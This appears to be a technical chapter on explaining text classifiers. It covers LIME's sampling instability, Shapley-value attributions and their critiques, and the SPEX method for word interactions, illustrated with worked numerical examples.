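Ribeiro and colleagues described two limits of LIME. First, the list of parts may be unable to express what the model responds to. Their example is a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of any region of the picture cannot explain. Word order raises the same problem for text, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. Second, a model may be so non-linear, even close to the text, that no linear surrogate can imitate it. They suggest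 measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered texts and showing the result to the user. The software returns R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant. For the three-word review with equal weights it is 0.43, so the scores of 0.10 leave out much of what the model does.

### Why two runs can disagree

LIME draws its altered texts at random, so a second run on the same text and model uses different ones. Each coefficient is an estimate, and if two words have similar coefficients, sampling error can change which one ranks higher or which one is listed.

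In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one decision by a random forest trained on medical measurements from breast cancer data, not text. They used 1,000 samples and asked for five features each time. Only three features appeared in every run, and even their order varied. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the variation to the Lasso, which tends to select some irrelevant features early. The Lasso does not affect the software's default feature selection for text, but the random sampling does.

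Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested text classifiers based on BERT and two related language models. They varied the number of altered texts from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one for 5,000. The average similarity was 84% and 82% on two of their datasets but 71.5% on IMDb film reviews, and it was generally lower for longer documents. On the film reviews, small changes in the number of altered texts produced very different explanations when that number was below about 4,000. The averages include these runs with fewer altered texts, so they probably overstate the disagreement between two runs at the default setting.

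Burger and colleagues also searched for small edits to the text that would change the explanation but not the decision. In a patient's description of symptoms, they replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The predicted disease stayed the same, but "joint", in "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh in the explanation. This is weaker evidence against LIME than the repeated runs, because the edits may have changed how the classifier used the other words, and an accurate explanation would then have to change too.

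The LIME software lets users fix the random seed, which makes its results repeatable. But this only hides the variation, because another seed might have put a different word at the top. Running LIME several times with different seeds and comparing the lists takes more queries, but it shows which words' rankings depend on the seed.

### Attempts to make LIME stable

The simplest remedy is to use more samples, and Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to decide how many. Each time their method adds a feature, it runs a statistical test to check whether the leading candidate would probably still lead in a fresh sample. If not, it generates more altered inputs and starts again. They added an upper limit because equally important features, like the words of the three-word review, would keep the test going indefinitely. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, object that the method takes much more computation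 time.

Another proposal, DLIME, avoids random sampling. It groups the training data into clusters and fits the surrogate to real examples from the cluster nearest to the input, so the result is the same every time. However, *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the approximation may be bad where training examples are scarce, and a customer with only query access has no training data to use. OptiLIME itself keeps the sampling and searches for the kernel width that best balances stability against fit. This is risky because, as the three-word review illustrates, changing the width changes what the scores measure, and the scores at the most stable width may not answer the user's question.

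Tan and colleagues trace much of the instability to the weights. In their calculation for an image with 20 regions, a version with half of them missing has a weight of about 10<sup>−70</sup>. Almost none of the samples affect the fit, so the penalty on large coefficients dominates. With more than 2,000 samples at this setting, the top-20 lists from different runs typically had only about 11 regions in common. But the calculation uses Euclidean distance. The default for text is cosine distance, which gives a half-deleted text a weight of 0.50, so tiny weights cannot be the main reason LIME is unstable on text.

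They solve this by sampling nearby versions more often instead of giving distant ones tiny weights. They prove that both procedures approach the same coefficients and that theirs needs far fewer samples. On 100 IMDb reviews it was more stable than LIME at every width they tried, especially the narrow ones. But some of this stability may arise because the samples barely differ from the original. Their formula keeps each part of the input with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−1/σ²</sup>). At a width of 0.25, it would delete a given word about once in nine million draws, so nearly every sample would be an exact copy of the original, and runs can agree perfectly without providing any information about the words' effects. On images, the overlap between top-20 lists from 1,024 samples was 0.998 at this width (1 means identical lists), but only 0.661 at a width of 5.

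*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogued nearly fifty variants of LIME, only two of them specifically for text. Half had no public code, and many of the papers compared their variant only with the original LIME, so it is hard to know which is best. The original is still popular, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes this to LIME being faster than exact SHAP and working with any model.

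## SHAP: sharing out the prediction among the words

LIME's scores need not add up to the change they are meant to explain. For "dull, boring, tedious" they total 0.30 with equal weights, although the three words together raise the probability of "negative" by 0.40. Lundberg and Lee instead started from the properties a set of scores should have, one of which is that the scores add up to the prediction. They then used a theorem from game theory to argue that only one set of scores has all these properties.

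In their framework, an explanation is itself a simple model. For a kept set S it predicts

g(S) = φ<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>i∈S</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>

where φ<sub>i</sub> is the attribution score of word i, and φ<sub>0</sub>, called the base value, is the prediction when no words are left. LIME's linear surrogate has this form, and Lundberg and Lee showed that five other published methods share it. These methods differ in how they choose the values of φ.

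### Adding the words in every order

SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the group's earnings when they join. The payments then depend on the order, since someone whose skills duplicate another member's adds little if that member is already there. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each member's payment over all possible orders. For a text, the members are the words and the earnings are the target score u(S).

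The three-word review has six orders. The first word to arrive raises the probability of "negative" from 0.5 to 0.9, and the other two add nothing:

| Order of arrival | Change from "dull" | Change from "boring" | Change from "tedious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull, boring, tedious | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| dull, tedious, boring | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| boring, dull, tedious | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| boring, tedious, dull | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
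| tedious, dull, boring | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| tedious, boring, dull | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

Each word scores 0.4/3, or about 0.133. The three scores and the base value of 0.5 add up to 0.9, the model's output for the full review.

In general, let B be the set of words that come before word i in a given order. The Shapley value is

φ<sub>i</sub> = (1/d!) × Σ<sub>orders</sub> [u(B ∪ {i}) − u(B)]

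Many orders have the same set B, so we can group them. If S is a set of words that does not contain i, there are |S|! ways to arrange the words of S before i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the rest after it. This gives the more common formula

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i.

The same average handles words that affect the prediction only in combination. If the tree classifies the YouTube comment as spam only when both "For" and "my" are present, whichever is added later raises the probability by 0.82. Each word is added after the other in half the orders, so each scores 0.41. Occlusion gave each the full 0.82.

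### The rules and the uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee state three properties. In the third, u and u′ are the target scores of two different models on the same text.

- Local accuracy: the base value and the scores add up to the model's output for the full text. In symbols, u(D) = φ<sub>0</sub> + Σ φ<sub>i</sub>, with φ<sub>0</sub> = u(∅).
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input scores zero. If x′<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent, then x′<sub>i</sub> = 0 implies φ<sub>i</sub> = 0.
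- Consistency: if word i adds at least as much under the second model as under the first, whatever other words are present, its score under the second model is at least as high. In symbols, if u′(S ∪ {i}) − u′(S) ≥ u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S) for every S without i, then φ<sub>i</sub>(u′) ≥ φ<sub>i</sub>(u).

Missingness has no effect when the features are the words of the text being explained, because all of them are present. Consistency prevents a word's score from falling when the word contributes more to the prediction. If a developer retrained a spam filter so that "channel" raised the spam probability by more in every context, a method without consistency could give "channel" a lower score than before.

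According to the theorem in the 2017 paper, Shapley values are the only scores of the additive form that have all three properties. The argument relies on Peyton Young's 1985 proof, which also required symmetry, meaning that two words that make the same change to every kept set must have the same score. Lundberg and Lee assumed symmetry in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), but dropped the assumption a year later because they had concluded that it followed from consistency.

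Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, and van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, both show that this was a mistake, with counterexamples that use one fixed order instead of the average over all orders. If "dull" is always added first, the scores for the review are 0.4, 0 and 0. These scores add up correctly. They are also consistent, because each score is the change the word makes to one particular kept set, and that change cannot shrink if the word adds at least as much to every kept set. Only symmetry rules them out. Van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem that includes symmetry and applies both symmetry and consistency only to features present in the input.

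Even the corrected theorem does not show that the model is additive. For a review cut down to one word, the Shapley scores predict 0.5 + 0.133 = 0.633, and for two words 0.767, while the black box returns 0.9 in both cases. LIME's surrogate with equal weights predicts 0.8 and 0.9. Over all eight kept sets, the squared errors add up to 0.27 for the Shapley scores and 0.08 for LIME. The Shapley scores match the model exactly on the full text and the empty text, but they fit the one- and two-word texts less well than LIME does.

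The theorem also assumes that the rules are the right ones. Lundberg and Lee tried to support this assumption by asking online workers to divide credit in simple stories. In one, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together received $5, a dollar for each correct answer of the best scorer. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In another, a sickness score was 5 for fever or cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither, and participants explained a score of 2. The Shapley value of each symptom is 1. People's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with the other methods tested. But there were only 52 participants in the first task and 30 in the second, and dividing prize money is the kind of problem Shapley's formula was designed for. The results suggest that people find the division reasonable, but they provide little evidence about whether it identifies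 the words a text classifier relied on.

### Why the methods give 0, 0.10 and 0.133

Occlusion, equally weighted LIME and SHAP all compute the score of "dull" as a weighted average of the same four numbers, which are the changes "dull" makes when it joins each possible set of the other words:

| Other words present | Change from adding "dull" | Weight in occlusion | Weight in LIME (equal weights) | Weight in SHAP |
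|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| boring | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| tedious | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| boring, tedious | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Score of "dull" | | 0 | 0.10 | 0.133 |
| Total for the three words | | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Occlusion uses only the last change, where "dull" is added to two words that already have much the same effect. LIME with equal weights takes the plain average of the four changes. Covert and colleagues point out that game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value, which was first used to measure power in voting. SHAP averages over the orders in which the three words can be added. "Dull" comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third, so the first and last changes each get a weight of one third, and the two changes where "dull" comes second get one sixth each.

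The difference between the two averages grows as more words duplicate each other's effect. Suppose any one of ten words is enough to raise the probability by 0.4, and adding more of them has no further effect. Each word has a Shapley value of 0.04, and the ten values add up to 0.4. For the Banzhaf value, a word raises the probability only when none of the other nine is present, which is the case in one of their 512 possible sets. Each word's Banzhaf value is therefore 0.4/512, and the ten values add up to less than 0.01.

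Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, because it divides the whole effect and takes interactions into account. They also note that if two words are merged into one unit, the unit's Banzhaf value is the sum of the two words' separate values, which is not generally true of the Shapley value. Treating "dull, boring" as one unit gives it a score of 0.2 by either method. This equals the sum of the two words' Banzhaf values (0.10 + 0.10) but is less than the sum of their Shapley values (0.133 + 0.133). The Shapley value of "tedious" also rises from 0.133 to 0.2, although neither the model nor the text has changed. Shapley values therefore depend on how one divides the text, so scoring each token and adding up the tokens of a word can give a different answer from scoring whole words.

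Integrated gradients also gave each word 0.133. The Shapley value switches each feature on in a single step. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that if one instead splits each feature's change from baseline to input into many tiny steps, and averages over random orders of all the steps, the result approaches integrated gradients. The two methods' scores can differ when the model is non-linear. For the function (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)³ with inputs 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the output is 216. Integrated gradients divide it into 180 and 36, and the Shapley value into 170 and 46.

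### Shapley values from LIME's regression

LIME's regression can return Shapley values too, if one chooses the weights correctly. Lundberg and Lee remove the complexity penalty and give each kept set of k words the weight

π(k) = (d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of different sets of k words. They call this the Shapley kernel. When k is 0 or d the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. This forces the surrogate to match the black box exactly on the empty text and the full text, which is the same as requiring local accuracy.

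For d = 3, the weight is 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3 for one word and 2/(3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3 for two, so the six kept sets in between count equally. Let a<sub>i</sub> be the change word i makes when added to the empty text, and c<sub>i</sub> its occlusion score. On the text that contains only word i, the surrogate's error is φ<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i</sub>. On the text that lacks only word i, the surrogate predicts u(D) − φ<sub>i</sub> and the black box returns u(D) − c<sub>i</sub>, so the error has size |φ<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub>|. The regression therefore minimises

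Σ [(φ<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i</sub>)² + (φ<sub>i</sub> − c<sub>i</sub>)²]

with the total of the scores fixed at u(D) − u(∅). Without that constraint, each score would be the midpoint between a<sub>i</sub> and c<sub>i</sub>. The constraint shifts all three by the same amount until they add up correctly.

In the review, each word has a<sub>i</sub> = 0.4 and c<sub>i</sub> = 0, so the midpoint is 0.2. The three midpoints total 0.6, which is 0.2 too much. Subtracting a third of the excess from each gives 0.133, the Shapley value.

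This is an easy test, since words with identical roles were bound to get equal scores. The small tree that returns 1 for "food" or for both "about" and "everything" is a harder test. On a text containing only those three words, "food" alone changes the output by 1 and each of the others alone by 0, while all three occlusion scores are 0. The midpoints are therefore 0.5, 0 and 0. Their sum is 0.5 short of the required total of 1, so each score rises by a third of that, giving 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167. Counting orders gives the same answer. "Food" makes the difference unless both other words come before it, which happens in two of the six orders, so its score is 4/6. "About" makes the difference only in the order "everything", "about", "food", so its score is 1/6, and by the same reasoning "everything" also scores 1/6.

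Van Batenburg gives a full proof for any number of features. Covert and colleagues trace the result to game theorists writing in 1988, and Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that they found the earlier version while preparing their paper.

The Shapley kernel gives its highest weights to nearly empty and nearly complete texts, whereas LIME's default kernel favours nearly complete texts and almost ignores nearly empty ones. In a twenty-word text, the Shapley kernel gives a kept set of one word or nineteen a weight of 0.05, and a set of ten a weight of about one in a million. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee explained a decision tree with ten features using both kernels, and some of the estimated effects changed sign. The choice of weights can therefore change the conclusion a reader would draw. The sign changes are evidence that LIME was wrong only if one already accepts the rules that lead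 to Shapley values.

### Avoiding a million queries

Exact Shapley values for a twenty-word text require 1,048,576 queries, which would take nearly three hours at a hundred queries a second. Users therefore compute approximations.

Permutation sampling draws some of the orders at random. For each order, the program adds the words one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction, then averages each word's changes over the orders. For a twenty-word text, all orders share the queries for the empty and full texts, and each order needs 19 more, so a hundred orders take 1,902 queries. The accuracy depends on how much a word's effect varies with its position in the order. In the three-word review, "dull" changes the prediction by 0.4 in a third of the orders and by 0 in the rest, so an estimate from a hundred random orders would typically be off by about 0.02.

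One improvement is to follow every order with its reverse. When two words interact, the later one gets the credit for the interaction, and reversing the order gives that credit to the other word. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that a single order and its reverse give exact Shapley values when words interact only in pairs. One order and its reverse therefore give "For" and "my" their exact values of 0.41 each. The three-word review also has a three-way interaction, so the proof doesn't cover it. If "boring" is in the middle, the two orders give "dull" and "tedious" 0.2 each and "boring" nothing.

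Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP, which samples kept sets and fits the weighted regression described above, so each query contributes to the estimates for all the words. They tested it on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of its 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP was more accurate than the earlier sampling method for the same number of queries, especially when the regression penalised large coefficients. LIME's estimates could differ substantially from the Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression and reports more accurate estimates than both Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling, which were among the four most accurate methods in a recent benchmark it cites.

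To check these estimates, users have to repeat the calculation with different random samples and see whether the scores change. They cannot check them by adding up the scores, as they can with integrated gradients. The changes within any single order always sum to u(D) − u(∅), and Kernel SHAP imposes the same total as a constraint, so the sum is correct even when the individual scores are far off.

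By default, the SHAP library arranges the tokens of a text in a tree, which divides the text into parts, those parts into smaller parts, and so on. It shares the credit among the largest parts first and then within each part. Game theorists call the results Owen values. According to the SHAP documentation, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced, instead of doubling with each token. The documentation also presents the grouping as an advantage for closely related features, because a group receives the credit it would have had as a single feature. For a linear model, the Owen and Shapley values are identical.

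For other models they can differ, and the grouping can break symmetry. Suppose the tree first divides the review into "dull, boring" and "tedious". These two parts play identical roles, so each receives 0.2. The first part's share is then split equally between its two words, so "dull" and "boring" get 0.1 each, while "tedious" keeps 0.2. The scores still add up to 0.4, but "tedious" appears twice as important as either of the other words, even though all three have the same effect on the model.

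For long texts, the SHAP library may score whole chunks instead of single tokens. Its documentation page *text plot* says that this happens when users want to explain a text with fewer queries than it has tokens, as they often do. In one of the page's film reviews, a passage of 82 tokens has a single score of 1.306 in log-odds. When the library makes a bar chart of token importance, it divides such a score equally among the tokens, which would give each about 0.016 here. A reader could mistake that number for a measurement of one word's effect.

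### Whether there is only one Shapley value

The uniqueness theorem applies once the target score of every kept set is fixed. The removal rule determines those scores, so changing the rule can change the Shapley values. Suppose deleting all three words of the review gives a probability of 0.5, as before, but replacing them with mask tokens gives 0.6. Switching from deletion to masking then lowers each word's Shapley value from 0.133 to 0.1.

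Real models show differences of this kind. *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial for the SHAP library, runs a classifier on "I like this movie." and gets a log-odds of 5.16 for "positive". Replacing "like" and "this" with a mask token each lowers the log-odds by 4.56, to 0.60, while replacing both words with a single "..." lowers it by 0.94, to 4.22. The formula for the Shapley value doesn't determine which replacement rule to use.

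Sundararajan and Najmi found that the choice can determine whether an unused feature receives credit. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements, and the model used only three. When they filled in missing features by averaging over similar patients, the other seven measurements also had non-zero Shapley values. A measurement that the model ignores can still help to predict one that it uses, so adding it to the kept set changes the average. This is consistent with the rules, which concern u(S), because the unused measurement does change u(S). But someone checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model uses it.

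They conclude that the variety of possible results makes the uniqueness theorem "meaningless". Their proposal, Baseline Shapley, replaces each missing feature with its value in one fixed reference input, so a feature the model doesn't use always scores zero. They prove a uniqueness theorem for this method too, with rules that refer to the model itself instead of to u(S). The user must still choose the reference input. The SHAP library masks text in a similar way, using a row of mask tokens as the reference.

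The choice of target score also affects the explanation. The tutorial explains another positive review first in probabilities and then in log-odds. In probabilities, "Worth" has the largest score, at 0.16, and "but" has −0.11. In log-odds, "but" has the largest score in absolute terms, at −1.74, and "Worth" has 1.25. The tutorial recommends log-odds, saying that probabilities are not additive, although Shapley values add up to the model's output on either scale.

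Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds and its final yes-or-no decision. The explanations differed in which feature was most important and in the signs of some scores. To see how a sign can change, suppose a word in a two-word text raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.60 when it is alone and lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 when the other word is present. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, which is +0.03 in probability. In log-odds the changes are +0.41 and −1.65, and the average is −0.62. Both signs are correct, because the rise is the larger change in probability and the fall is the larger change in log-odds.

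"Meaningless" is too strong, though. Once the user has chosen the units of text, the removal rule and the target score, the rules still determine how to summarise the results. If two exact Shapley explanations of the same decision disagree, at least one of those choices must differ. With LIME, the cause could also be the kernel width or the number of words in the explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue more generally in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which rules one prefers. They say the definition of u(S) is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and ask researchers to report it with the scores.

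## The case that single-word scores cannot describe a model

Even after the user has settled the units of text, the removal rule and the target score, one number per word may be too few to describe what the model does. The phrase "not good" is enough to show this. Suppose a classifier returns these probabilities of "positive":

| Kept set | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| (no words) | 0.5 |
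| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.4 |
| not, good | 0.1 |

"Good" raises the probability by 0.4 when it stands alone and lowers it by 0.3 when "not" is present. "Not" lowers it by 0.1 alone and by 0.8 when "good" is present. Occlusion measures only the effect of removing each word from the full phrase, so "good" scores −0.3 and "not" scores −0.8. Shapley values average the two changes for each word, so the scores are +0.05 and −0.45. LIME with equal weights gives the same scores for a two-word text.

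It is natural to read such scores as predictions of what an edit would do:

| Edit | Change implied by occlusion | Change implied by Shapley values | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "good" from "not good" | +0.3 | −0.05 | +0.3 |
| Delete "not" from "not good" | +0.8 | +0.45 | +0.8 |
| Delete both words | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Add "good" to an empty text | −0.3 | +0.05 | +0.4 |
| Add "not" to an empty text | −0.8 | −0.45 | −0.1 |

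Occlusion scores correctly give the effect of deleting either word alone, but adding them implies that deleting both would raise the probability from 0.1 to 1.2. They would also lead a reader to think that "good" always counts against a positive verdict. The Shapley values are right only about deleting both words. The score of 0.05 for "good" gives the wrong direction for the effect of deleting it and suggests that the word hardly matters.

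No other pair of scores would solve the problem. A single number for "good" has to represent both +0.4 and −0.3, so it must be wrong by at least 0.35 in one of the two cases. A pair of scores has no separate term for the interaction, 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.7, which is the joint effect of the two words (−0.4) minus the sum of their separate effects (0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3). The starting value of 0.5, the two separate effects and the interaction together reproduce all four probabilities. The Shapley values split the interaction equally, taking 0.35 from each word, and a reader who sees only these values cannot undo the split.

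### Correct scores that mislead

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Shapley values suit additive models but can be uninformative about others. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from its average, which most people would accept as its importance. If the model instead multiplies together independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With two inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input scores 0.5, even though adding 1 to the first would raise the output by only 0.1 and adding 1 to the second would raise it by 10.

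A positive score can also suggest the wrong action. Kumar and colleagues consider a person whose rating is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. The average rating is 0. Someone with x = 1 has a rating of 2, so x gets a Shapley value of +2, and this person might conclude that a higher x would help. But 2 is the highest possible rating, and raising x to 2 would lower the rating to 1.

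Critics of single-word scores also draw on social science research, which finds that people explain an event by contrasting it with one that did not happen. Shapley values contrast the prediction with the average prediction, and there may be no input that produces that average. For a text, the contrast is usually with an empty or fully masked text. Someone who asks why a model classified a review as negative probably wants a contrast with a similar positive review.

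### Questions on which the scores are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from a reference, which may be an average over several inputs. A method is linear if it treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of one-feature functions.

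Suppose a user must decide from the scores whether a model's output rises or falls as a certain feature increases. We can measure how often the user is right when the output rises and how often they are right when it falls, taking each rate for the worst-case model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the two rates cannot add up to more than 1, which is the total the user would get by tossing a coin or always giving the same answer.

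In the simplest case, a model with one feature, completeness sets the score to f(x) minus the average output over the reference inputs. Adjusting the model's output far from x changes this average and can produce any score, whether the model rises or falls near x. Two models can therefore have the same score but opposite slopes at x.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over an interval around its current value and that some reference inputs lie outside that interval. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption, but linear models do not, and for them the scores are informative.

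A word that is either present or absent does not meet the first condition. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features, but only to those with more than a few values. The same problem can still arise with words. One of the trees in the discussion of LIME returns 1 if a text contains "food" or contains both "about" and "everything". A second tree returns 1 if the text contains "food" and at least one of the other two words. For a text of just these three words, both trees return 1 and have Shapley values of 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167. Deleting "food" leaves the first tree's output at 1 but lowers the second's to 0, and nobody could predict this from the scores. LIME with equal weights also gives both trees the same scores, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. Occlusion gives them different scores because it makes this deletion.

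In longer texts, a word's Shapley value depends even less on the effect of deleting that word alone. In a text of d words, that effect has a weight of 1/d, so in a twenty-word text one twentieth of it counts toward the score.

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether the scores work for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. The second question matters for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but were also close to guessing on images.

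None of the datasets was text. Both questions concern small changes to the input, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients compare the input with references that may be far from it. The results are good evidence against using these scores to predict the effects of small changes, but they do not show that the methods divide the prediction incorrectly.

Direct tests can still answer these questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that querying the model at enough nearby points reveals whether a feature matters, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example of a ten-pixel watermark, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90% of the models that are sensitive to it, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For text, testing the effect of deleting "food" takes one extra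 query, as does testing the effect of replacing it with "service". Finding out whether any combination of words would reverse the decision is much harder.

### The objection from formal logic

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) judge the scores by a logical standard. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if it contains no smaller sufficient set. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

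Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small model for which Shapley values fail this standard:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The decision to explain is the last row, where the value of feature 1 alone guarantees an output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. u(S) is the average output over the missing features, with 0 and 1 equally likely. It is 0.75 when both features are missing, 1 when only feature 1 is known, 1.25 when only feature 2 is known, and 1 when both are known. Feature 1 changes the average by +0.25 when added first and −0.25 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 changes it by +0.5 when added first and 0 when added second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Replacing the average with a fixed reference input of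 (0, 0) still gives feature 2 the higher score, 1 compared with 0.5 for feature 1.

To see how common such failures are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features. For more than 99% of these functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero score for some input. The extreme pattern in the table, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature has a non-zero score, never occurred. Huang and Marques-Silva also proved that misleading scores can occur with any larger number of features. But a count over all possible functions is weak evidence of how often trained models behave this way.

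One reply is that the Shapley value measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output, on average. When feature 1 is unknown, learning that feature 2 equals 1 raises the expected output, and the score of 0.25 reflects this. The score is misleading only to someone who wants to know what guaranteed the output.

The critics would keep the Shapley formula but change the definition of u(S), which they blame for the fault. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) proposes setting u(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features under this definition with those from the SHAP software on eleven datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average similarity ranged from 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers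 to 0 for handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong for the iris data but fair for several of the other datasets.

If the classifier chooses "negative" whenever the probability of "positive" is below 0.5, the new definition gives "not" a score of 1 and "good" a score of 0 in "not good". These scores describe the decision correctly, since "not" is enough to make it negative. But they don't show that "good" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.4 to 0.1. Checking that a set is sufficient for every possible input is also impractical for complex models, so the critics' software checks only a sample.

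### Scoring groups of words

A more direct answer to the sceptics is to report interactions between words as well as scores for single words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time give "never" and "fails" positive scores, though the positive meaning comes from their combination. The paper's method, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), finds the pair.

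The difficulty, as with occlusion, is the number of groups. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and more than 166 million sets of three. Earlier methods examined every group up to a chosen size and became impractical beyond about 20 features.

SPEX uses the Fourier transform for functions of yes-or-no inputs. It gives each group of words T a coefficient

F(T) = (1/2<sup>d</sup>) × Σ<sub>S</sub> (−1)<sup>|S∩T|</sup> u(S)

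and the coefficients give back the target score of any kept set:

u(S) = Σ<sub>T</sub> (−1)<sup>|S∩T|</sup> F(T)

The sign is plus if S keeps an even number of the words in T, and minus if it keeps an odd number. For "not good", the coefficients are 0.475 for the empty group, −0.025 for "good", 0.225 for "not" and −0.175 for the pair. The sum for the full phrase is 0.475 + 0.025 − 0.225 − 0.175 = 0.1, as it should be. Multiplying the coefficient of a group of k words by (−2)<sup>k</sup> gives the average effect of adding the word for single words (+0.05 for "good" and −0.45 for "not"), and the interaction for the pair (−0.7).

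The transform produces as many coefficients as there are kept sets, so it offers a saving only if the coefficients are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are close to zero. Kang and colleagues found this sparsity in the language models they studied, and found that the large coefficients usually involve fewer than five words.

SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. It connects the words at random to eight switches, and keeps a word if an odd number of its switches are on. The switches have 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 settings, and SPEX queries the model once for each. The Fourier transform of the 256 results has only 256 coefficients, each the sum of many coefficients of the full function. If few of those are large, many of the sums contain just one large coefficient.
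2. To find out which group a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 queries with certain words flipped, removing them where it had kept them and the reverse. This changes the coefficient's sign only if the group contains an odd number of the flipped words. After enough repetitions, the pattern of signs identifies the group. SPEX chooses the flips using an error-correcting code, so it can tolerate some wrong signs.
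3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found, which may leave another large one alone in its sum, and tries again. It uses three different random wirings of the switches, which gives it more chances to separate the coefficients.

For a text of d words, the number of queries is roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log<sub>2</sub> d, where the 5 sets the group size and amount of noise the code can handle. For 1,000 words, this is about 38,000 queries. Texts of this length are feasible because doubling the number of words adds only 3,840 queries, while it multiplies the number of pairs by four and the number of triples by eight.

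Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with a small sentiment classifier, and on 100 questions from each of two reading datasets with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured how well each explanation predicted the target score for 10,000 random partial versions of each text. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score single features. This comparison puts SHAP at a greater disadvantage than LIME, because LIME's scores are fitted to partial texts like these.

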